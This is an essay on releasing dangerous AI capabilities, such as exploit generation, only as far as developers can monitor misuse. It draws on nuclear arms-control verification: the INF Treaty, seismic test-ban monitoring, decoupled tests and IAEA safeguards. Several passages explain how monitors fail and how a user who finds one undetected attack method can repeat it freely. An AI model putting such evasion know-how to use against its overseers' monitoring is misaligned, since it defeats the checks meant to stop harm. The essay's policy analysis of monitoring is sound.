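# Releasing AI capabilities only as far as misuse can be monitored

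## The proposal, and a test for any monitoring system

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models are useful and dangerous for the same reason. A model that can find unknown security flaws in a program's code helps the program's maintainers repair them, but it also helps criminals use them to break in. The companies that build such models choose who may use these abilities and on what terms. One proposal is that they should release a dangerous capability only as far as their monitoring can detect its misuse.

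Arms control has dealt with this kind of problem the longest. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists what nuclear agreements and possible AI agreements have in common: they restrict companies as well as governments, the inspected party has secrets to protect, the opponents have ample resources, and the equipment has peaceful uses. Baker is writing about treaties between states. A developer monitoring its own customers can observe them more directly, because the model runs on machines it controls, but it faces many of the same difficulties.

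### One capability, two kinds of user

A software vulnerability is a mistake in code that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of it. Anyone who has the exploit can use it until the maintainers learn of the flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Attackers and maintainers do much of the same work. A maintainer may also want a working exploit, as proof that the flaw is real, so a request for one is often not enough to show what the person intends.

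*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how developers can favour defenders, describes a scenario with such a model. The developer sets a goal of fixing holes in widely used open-source libraries. It then selects security researchers and open-source programmers, checks who they are, and gives them the model before anyone else, rather than withholding it or publishing it. Refusing everybody would leave defenders without the model, while attackers could still use freely available models slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or build their own.

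### Three rules for granting access

Under the strict rule, nobody gets access to a dangerous capability if the developer cannot verify misuse. The rule's appeal is that it leaves little room for commercial pressure, because release depends on whether the developer has the means of verification. Its drawback is that it also denies the capability to defenders.

The proportional rule widens access as monitoring improves. The developer first gives access to users it can identify and watch closely, then adds others once it can monitor them too. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes a similar scheme with three approaches, Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Towards the middle of this scale, a large number of well-intentioned hackers would be able to generate exploits under managed and monitored access. At the restrictive end, an operator such as a government would keep the model to itself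 and run simulated attacks for other organisations as a service. The position on the scale depends mainly on how dangerous the model is and on how competent and important the defender is, with monitoring as one of several controls. The proportional rule instead sets access according to how good the monitoring is, so it needs a way to measure that.

The resilience rule is to release the capability anyway and put the effort into defences. It draws on the reasoning in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that as the cost of developing advanced AI falls, controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible, so society should reduce the harm that follows once the capability has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of such measures, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and agreed procedures for responding to cyberattacks. Both works treat resilience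 as an addition to controls on the models themselves, whereas the rule relies on defences alone. The *International AI Safety Report* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

### Structured access and staged release

Two established practices already put parts of these rules into effect. One, which Shevlane (2022) named in *Structured Access*, is to let people use an AI model through a service its developer controls, without giving them the model itself. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer has to control use (who may ask for what) as well as modification and copying, because a user who has the model can retrain it to remove the limits. An early case was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved customers used over the internet. Structured access lets a developer monitor how people use the model, block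 those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

Publishing the model gives all of that up. Shevlane argues that there is no halfway point where a user knows enough to do only the beneficial things. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could either get nothing from it or find substitute code online and get everything.

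Staged release means giving access in steps, to more users or with more functions each time. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing smaller versions first and the full model after about nine months. Staged release controls the pace of access, but does not by itself let the developer monitor use or withdraw the model. The developer can still stop or reverse the release if each step adds users to a service it controls. If each step is a download, the developer gains time to learn from the weaker version, but nobody can recall the copies.

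### Why monitoring does not settle whether anyone broke the rules

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party or user is doing. Verification is judging, from that and other evidence, whether the party is keeping a rule. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a study for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts: the treaty's wording, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation, and resolution of any problems. Woolf considers evaluation more political than technical, because someone has to decide whether an ambiguous activity breaks the rule and whether it matters.

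Hawkish critics of arms control in the 1980s stressed the difference between observing an activity and detecting cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed the belief that the two abilities are much the same among the false assumptions of earlier policy. The critics were right on that narrow point, and it also applies to monitoring AI use. A complete record of requests for help with vulnerability research does not show which researcher plans to sell the result.

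Proving that no violation occurred is even harder. One incriminating conversation can show that a customer broke the rules, but no number of innocent ones can show that every customer followed them. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats it as a logical limit that evidence can prove non-compliance but never total compliance. It describes a school of American opinion that demanded the impossible proof anyway, with the slogan that nobody had ever found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. No evidence could count against that slogan, because anything found would not have been successfully hidden.

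If a monitor raises no alarm, that is some evidence against misuse, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the monitor was to catch misuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a given user is misusing a model. If the monitor would catch misuse 20% of the time and raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 8%. If it would catch misuse 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

A supporter of the strict rule has to say what "cannot verify" means. If it means that the developer cannot prove that there is no misuse, the rule forbids all access forever, even for defenders the developer knows by name. The rule therefore needs a weaker standard than proof.

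### Adequate verification

American officials developed such a standard during four decades of negotiation with the Soviet Union. According to SIPRI's chapter, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the country to respond effectively. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which Woolf explains also meant detecting lesser violations that might call for a political response.

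Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition of effective verification while defending the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The physicist David Hafemeister quotes it from the Senate record in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Verification was effective if, when the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect this in time to respond and deny it the benefit. This is very nearly the old "adequate" standard, and Woolf also finds the two hard to tell apart in practice. "Adequate" seems the more honest label, since it means only good enough. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added the requirement that verification also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

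Nitze acknowledged that the standard would let some cheating go undetected. In a December 1987 speech to the National Press Club, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that nobody could guarantee the Soviets would not hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of such a guarantee, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he said the Soviets could not flight-test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain their bases without being detected. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze told the Senate the following month that a secret force would also grow less reliable with time. Senator Jesse Helms was unpersuaded, and cited military intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets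 might have 300 more missiles than the 650 they admitted to.

The argument was tested soon afterwards, in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a Soviet type that the treaty covered. The United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had these missiles. Hafemeister puts the number at 72, compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but the US government found a probable violation. The monitoring had failed to catch every missile, but that failure is much less serious by Nitze's standard, and the US government still concluded in 1993 that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

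Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, described the logic as a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. This works for missiles because a few extra make little difference. The larger the arsenals, the more hidden cheating can be tolerated. SIPRI's chapter describes a proposed ban on producing weapons material under which verification would count as adequate even if the other side could secretly make enough each year for about 1,000 bombs. Brown himself pointed out that this would look bad on the front page of a newspaper.

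AI misuse may have no such slack. A single exploit is easy to hide among ordinary security work and can shut down a hospital. Such an exploit is both small and serious, a combination that Brown's argument rules out. Nitze's standard can still apply, but someone has to redefine what counts as significant.

The analogy with arms control also reverses when verification fails, because rejecting an unverifiable treaty leaves the weapons unrestricted, while rejecting unverifiable access to an AI model keeps the capability restricted. In both fields, the sensible comparison is with what would happen otherwise. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) published advice that a government unable to verify an agreement effectively should admit this, and may still pursue the agreement if the national interest favours it.

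### Four questions for any monitor

Nitze's standard breaks down into questions that apply to a treaty inspectorate and to an AI company alike:

1. Does the forbidden act leave a trace that the monitor can see?
2. What share of the actors and places where it could happen does the monitor cover?
3. Does detection come before the harm?
4. Can anyone respond?

The INF argument relied on traces, because a missile is very hard to detect in a shed but not in flight. Inspectors have done worst on coverage, or monitoring reach. Baker found that nuclear inspections built around the sites governments had declared repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

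*SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979) estimated that a major weapons programme took at least ten years from research to deployment, so Cold War monitors had time to react even if they discovered one late. By contrast, an intruder with a working exploit needs only the time it takes to run it.

On response, Woolf notes that a treaty can be called verifiable whether or not a government would act on what it found, and many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the US government to do nothing. An AI company can close an account in moments, but it can't recover an exploit that the user has already copied.

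Doing well on one question does not make up for failing another. For example, a monitor that detects every attack in the places it covers will still miss most attacks if it covers only a tenth of the places where they happen.

### What repeated chances are worth

Weak monitors can still be useful against repeated cheating. Suppose a monitor catches each violation with probability p, independently of the others. All of n violations escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.2 and n = 10, that chance is about 89%.

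| Chance of catching each violation | 1 violation | 4 violations | 10 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.9% |

Repeated cheating is more likely to be detected, which helps an inspector if the other side has to cheat many times to gain anything. The first violation caught exposes the scheme, and the response can undo whatever the earlier ones achieved. Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. SIPRI's chapter contrasts analysts who want a 90% chance of detecting a secret nuclear test with others who think 30% would deter a government. If each test independently has a 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one in seven is over 90%.

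Repeated chances to catch an offender don't help when a single act does the damage. In that case n is 1, and the monitor in the middle row has a 20% chance of catching it. The 89% is the chance of catching a repeat offender at least once, not the share of attacks the monitor stops. At p = 0.2, a persistent offender gets away with four violations on average before the first catch. That matters very little if each violation is a hidden missile, but it is a disaster if each one cripples a hospital.

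A single violation can offer several chances of detection if its preparation is visible. Milburn and Watman applied the same arithmetic to the stages of one weapons programme. A new missile had to pass through development, testing, production and deployment, and with a 50% chance of detection at each stage, all four would escape notice about 6% of the time. So n should count the separate opportunities to notice something before the harm. An AI company has many such opportunities when a user builds an exploit over weeks of requests, but only one when a user has done the rest elsewhere and needs one last answer.

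All these figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, and an intelligent opponent will try to make that assumption false. Suppose a monitor always catches one of five methods of attack and never catches the other four. Its average detection rate is still 20%, but an attacker who has found a safe method can repeat it a hundred times without raising the risk of being caught. Cold War monitors had some protection against this, because satellites, radars and radio receivers have different blind spots. When an AI service passes every request through the same filter, there is much less reason to multiply the probabilities of missing each attempt.

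## Nuclear test bans and seismology

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958, and for five years they argued mostly about which explosions one side could detect on the other's territory. The bans that followed roughly matched what could be detected. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground tests, and a 1996 treaty, which is still not in force, bans all tests. Size is usually measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 13 kilotons.

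Fallout from nuclear tests in the open air gave governments both a reason to ban the tests and a way to detect them. In 1954 debris from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Such debris also drifts across borders, where anyone can collect it. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, monitoring posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the air within 5 to 20 days. But in September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, deep enough under Nevada that no debris escaped. The only sign that reached other countries was a small tremor, much like an earthquake's.

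### The Geneva experts and their control posts

In July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Rainier was the only underground nuclear test anyone had data from, and that even this data was in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the greatest distance at which instruments had detected Rainier was 250 miles (400 kilometres), then changed this to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. The new figure came from a recording in Alaska, which showed many other signals of about the same size that day.

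The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. Western delegates pointed out that swapping a few wires in a station would reverse the reading, so they did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

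The delegations proposed networks of very different sizes. The Soviets wanted 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 posts. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference adopted Penney's plan in August, but nobody built the network.

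The remaining 10% would need a visit to the site. Estimates ranged from 20 such events a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The experts did not settle who would order the visits. The West wanted a visit after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller complained that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion.

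The plan lost American support within months. In January 1959 US negotiators said that new Nevada tests, the Hardtack II series, had shown that Penney's network could reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons up, not from five. Only two of the eight Hardtack explosions had produced usable data. The seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the true number for those two countries was found to be about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated how well a network could detect them.

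### The quarrel over inspections

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. It also asked for a quota of inspections covering about 30% of unidentified events, or some 20 a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the magnitude limit the next month, but they also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and rejected the quota. They feared inspectors would be spies, and thought the number of visits should be a political decision. Later they offered three a year. By the end of 1962 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

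American research had meanwhile reduced the number of seismic events that could not be identified. In August 1962 US officials expected only 10 to 15 a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union. Three inspections a year would have covered 20% to 30% of them, close to the share that Washington had thought in 1960 would deter cheating. The two sides were therefore closer than they seemed, although this comparison slightly overstates how good the Soviet offer was. By then the Americans wanted to ban smaller tests too, and small earthquakes are much more common. The Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above 4.0.

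The talks also took place during an informal moratorium, which the Soviet Union broke in September 1961 with its largest test series yet. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium. Seismometers could not have detected this research because it involved no explosions.

In July 1963 the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and agreed within days to ban the rest. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and no verification provisions, so each country would rely on its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country.

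### How seismologists recognise an explosion

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth. The fastest are P-waves, which compress and stretch the rock like sound in air. Shear waves, which move the rock from side to side, arrive later.

Detection means distinguishing these waves from the constant background of wind, surf and traffic. The standard software compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and flags a sudden rise. Stations can detect weaker signals by using several sensors. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that sensitivity improves by roughly the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can detect signals about a quarter as strong as one sensor can, though the gain is somewhat smaller in practice. In 1985 an array of sensors in Norway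 easily recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away.

Seismologists then locate the source by comparing when the waves reached different stations, which requires knowing how fast the waves travel through the rock. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in New Mexico, about 350 metres underground. The standard calculation placed it about 130 kilometres down, where only an earthquake could occur. The calculated location was also so far off that the actual site would have fallen outside the 200 square kilometres the Soviets proposed to let inspectors search.

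Identifying a seismic event as a nuclear test is harder than detecting it. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, written by an official of the US National Security Council, reported that the American system of the time would detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more with near certainty, but could not identify them as nuclear. By the 1980s seismologists could rule out most events quickly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that over 90% of Soviet seismic events were either too deep to be explosions or in places where nobody could plausibly test. For the rest, seismologists compared the types of wave each event produced. An explosion presses evenly on the surrounding rock and produces mainly compressional waves, while in an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other and produce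 stronger shear waves.

Mining blasts remain hard to tell from nuclear tests because they are explosions too. Mines usually fire large charges in a rapid sequence, about a fifth of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the seismic signal. But some legitimate blasts lack this pattern, so its absence does not prove that an explosion was a nuclear test.

### Why legal Soviet tests looked too big

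In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions that large were easy to detect, but it was hard to measure them precisely enough to tell a legal test of 140 kilotons from an illegal one of 200.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's energy, or yield, from its magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one extra unit means waves ten times as large. Richards and Zavales give two formulas that researchers later fitted to explosions at the main test sites, with the yield Y in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

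- Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, which was legal, works out as follows:

1. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08.
2. An analyst who assumes Nevada's geology solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which gives log Y = 2.67.
3. The estimated yield is therefore about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

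The rocks beneath the two sites cause this difference. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that Nevada lies over hot, possibly partly molten rock, which absorbs much of the seismic energy. The Soviet site lies on old, cold rock that transmits it well. The American formula was based on Nevada tests because, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) note, the US government had published the yields of enough of them. It had no such figures for Soviet tests. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data to calibrate the sites, but only once both countries had ratified it. The US Senate delayed ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

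American agencies corrected for the geology, but experts argued about how large the correction should be. If it was too small, legal tests near the limit would look illegal. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts used the same methods on American tests, about the same number were above it. If a country often tests at the limit, random error will push some estimates over it.

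The study also explains why random error does little to help a country cheat. American officials described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. At that accuracy, a 200-kiloton test has about a one in five chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, but the chance that five such tests would all do so is about 1 in 2,500. An error in the geological correction is more serious because it shifts the estimates for every test at the site in the same direction, and more data from the same site does not remove it.

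In 1988 the American and Soviet governments agreed to measure yield directly. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each let the other's scientists set up equipment at its test site for one explosion. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield without any assumption about distant rock. Seismologists could then compare the magnitude of the explosion at the Soviet site with a yield that both sides had measured. The comparison supported the larger correction, although it could not show the yield of any particular earlier test. The experiment also set a precedent for foreign scientists working at each other's test sites. The governments negotiated a new protocol with on-site measurements, and the treaty finally entered into force in December 1990.

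### Muffling a test in a cavity

The biggest obstacle to banning small tests was the theory of decoupling, which the American physicist Albert Latter presented in early 1959. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls and the rock springs back instead of cracking, so much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could make the signal up to 300 times weaker. When American scientists presented the theory in Geneva, Soviet delegates asked why the United States was working out how to evade a treaty if it wanted one.

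The United States tested the idea with two nuclear explosions in a Mississippi salt dome. Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, blew out a cavity about 34 metres across in 1964. Two years later, scientists exploded Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than expected from the same device packed tightly in salt, a reduction of about 1.85 in magnitude.

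A 70-fold reduction is still large, but it is hard to achieve in secret. That figure applies to low-frequency waves, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimated a reduction of only seven to ten times at high frequencies. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study expected a reduction of 20 to 40 times in hard rock, with much uncertainty about the reduction in any given cavity. Kitov estimates a reduction of five to ten times in a long, tunnel-like cavity.

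The size of the cavity is another limit. By Kitov's estimate, a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would need a radius of about 43 metres. The tester has to dig the cavity, dispose of the rock and stop radioactive gas from leaking through cracks, all without attracting attention. American planners once expected a purpose-built cavity for a test of only 0.1 kilotons to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it.

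The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that no method of hiding a nuclear test was credible above ten kilotons. Most experts thought that a good seismic network inside the Soviet Union, with strict rules on large chemical explosions, could monitor a test limit of about five kilotons. No convincing evidence showed that anyone could reliably tell a muffled test below one or two kilotons from a mining blast or a small earthquake.

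### The comprehensive ban and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The conference that negotiated it worked by consensus and could not agree on the text. The UN General Assembly instead adopted the treaty by a vote in September 1996, as IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts in *30 years later* (2026).

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System. The full design has 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories. The CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 were certified and working. The system can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about half a kiloton (500 tonnes of TNT) or more. Penney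 hoped for a threshold of five kilotons with three times as many main land posts as the 50 primary seismic stations in today's design.

Most of the system's practical experience has come from North Korea, which announced six tests between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all of them, including the first, which was under a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. It was harder to prove that the explosions were nuclear. A Canadian station picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the first test. The network found none after the second test in 2009, and took more than seven weeks to find some after the third in 2013.

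Baker identifies no known major failure of this system. That record is good, but it is little evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country tried to hide. North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests, and any test that went unnoticed would be missing from the record.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents objected that other countries could cheat with tests too small to detect, and that the United States might one day need tests to keep its own weapons reliable. In 2012, the National Academies answered the first objection partly by assessing what a country could gain from such small tests. According to Liang, the study found that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could let a country improve its designs and check that some compact weapons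 worked. The academies judged that Russia or China would need several tests of multiple kilotons to deploy a really new type of strategic weapon, and that monitors would probably detect these even if the country tried to hide them.

This is again the argument for adequate verification, that a country gains little from cheating that is small enough to hide. The academies' own figures weaken it somewhat, since the 500-tonne threshold is within the range where tests can improve a design. A country with long testing experience could learn something useful without the network identifying the explosion. But it could not be sure of escaping detection, because the network is much more sensitive in some places than its global threshold suggests. Liang cites an estimate that records of past explosions at a known test site may help the network detect new underground explosions there as small as a few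 tons or less.

### The 2026 accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States for the first time directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He also said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

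Another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details eleven days later. A station in Kazakhstan, some 450 miles from China's old test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from around the site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

Independent experts have been less sure. The CTBTO said that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that it could not determine the cause from this data alone. Its estimated locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a signal, in which the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. It warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one station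 has good data, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Satellite photographs did not settle the matter either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

Kitov searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals similar to those of earlier events in the same area. The official bulletin listed one event in the region, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. The new search produced 30, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with a history of such activity and occurred during the hours when mines and other industry operate. Analysts still have to check the candidates that an automatic search like this produces. Because there are so many candidates below the official threshold, a small signal on the day of the alleged test is weak evidence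 that a test took place.

The size of the event is consistent with the accusation. Magnitude 2.75 would mean a yield of about five tons if the formula for the Soviet site held for such tiny explosions and for Chinese rock, but those are big assumptions. A test of 100 to 200 tons could appear that small if it took place in a hard-rock cavity that reduced its apparent yield 20 to 40 times. A five-ton mining blast without a cavity could also produce the same magnitude. The US government may have other intelligence, but the public evidence justifies only suspicion and is not enough to conclude that the accusation is true.

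Once the treaty is in force, it will allow on-site inspections, in which inspectors could look for radioactive gas or a cavity. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify it, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty can enter into force only after all 44 listed countries ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not.

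Washington has resorted to diplomacy and research. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports quiet talks with China that have touched on the suspected tests. On 30 September the US government set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an imitation of a muffled test. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the monitoring network also has financial problems.

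### How the test bans do on the four questions

The greatest strength of test-ban monitoring is its coverage, which few other monitoring systems match. Seismic waves cross borders, so the network does not depend on governments declaring where they test. A test at a secret site is as easy to detect as one at a known site with the same geology, except that the known site has past records for comparison.

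Whether a nuclear test leaves a recognisable trace depends on the size of the explosion. Experts can recognise the trace of a test of several kilotons even if someone tries to muffle the explosion, but a test of a hundred tons may leave only a faint signal among many similar ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans both, so it prohibits more than its network can monitor.

Delays in detection are rarely a problem. A test does no direct military harm, and a country usually needs years to turn the results into a weapon it can deploy, so even xenon detected seven weeks after the test is useful.

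The weak point is the response to a detected or suspected test. North Korea kept testing for eleven years even though the network detected every test and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In the Chinese case, there is not even an agreed way to find out what happened.

### Was it right to leave out underground tests in 1963?

There is a good case that it was. The treaty ended American, Soviet and British testing in the open air, which had been spreading fallout around the world, and it needed no inspectors. The alternative was probably no treaty. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if Khrushchev had accepted more inspections. In 1962, a panel under Paul Nitze had estimated that the proposed network would miss explosions of up to 10 to 20 kilotons in loose ground, which were large enough for the Soviets to study most of the important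 principles of weapons design.

But the exemption let testing continue. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, and Richards and Zavales see no sign that the treaty held back the superpowers' weapons. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a comprehensive ban without the control posts as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and with the posts they could have done about ten times better.

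The exemption was also much wider than the limits of monitoring required. Doubts about detection justified exempting small underground tests, but the 1963 treaty set no limit on underground yields, and the first limit, eleven years later, was 150 kilotons. In February 1962, American instruments outside the Soviet Union had promptly detected and identified a Soviet underground test of 40 to 50 kilotons. The ban above magnitude 4.75 that both governments had accepted in principle in 1960 would easily have covered that test. The exemption was this wide partly because the weapons laboratories and armed forces wanted to go on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support.

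In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment outlined a way to avoid this. The two countries would first ban tests above ten kilotons, which they could already monitor, while building a network designed to monitor down to one or two. They would then lower the limit as they learned what the network could actually detect. This is close to the proportional rule for AI access, except that better monitoring would extend a ban instead of a permission. In both cases someone has to commit in advance to reviewing the limit. The 1963 treaty set no schedule for review, and a treaty banning the remaining tests came 33 years later.

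## IAEA safeguards on nuclear material

A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it can test a nuclear weapon. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, track this material to try to catch a weapons programme while the country is still obtaining it. Baker explains that getting the material is the hardest step in building a bomb. Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive and fairly rare, which makes them unusually easy to track.

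### Nuclear technology in return for inspection

Civil and military nuclear programmes need much of the same equipment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations. The same centrifuges, connected differently, can raise it to about 90%, the level weapons designers want. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be separated from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing.

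The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, deals with this through a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and commits other members to sharing it. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament but did not have to accept inspection, and the IAEA checks only selected facilities there. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states in 2024. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022.

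IAEA safeguards are the closest nuclear precedent for granting access to a dangerous capability on condition that somebody monitors its use. But the IAEA cannot take the capability back, because a country that expels the inspectors keeps its reactors, centrifuges and engineers. The IAEA can suspend its own assistance and ask for supplied materials to be returned, but Baker does not consider these measures a strong deterrent. In this respect, the arrangement is more like letting someone download an AI model than selling access to a hosted one.

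### Keeping the accounts

The basic method is material accountancy, which works like a financial audit. The government declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators keep accounts of how much material each area holds, receives and sends out. The government also submits each facility's design, and inspectors check the building against it during and after construction so that they know where material could leave.

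Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count items, tip cans to feel whether they are full, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They give at least 24 hours' notice of routine visits and make extra visits at random times.

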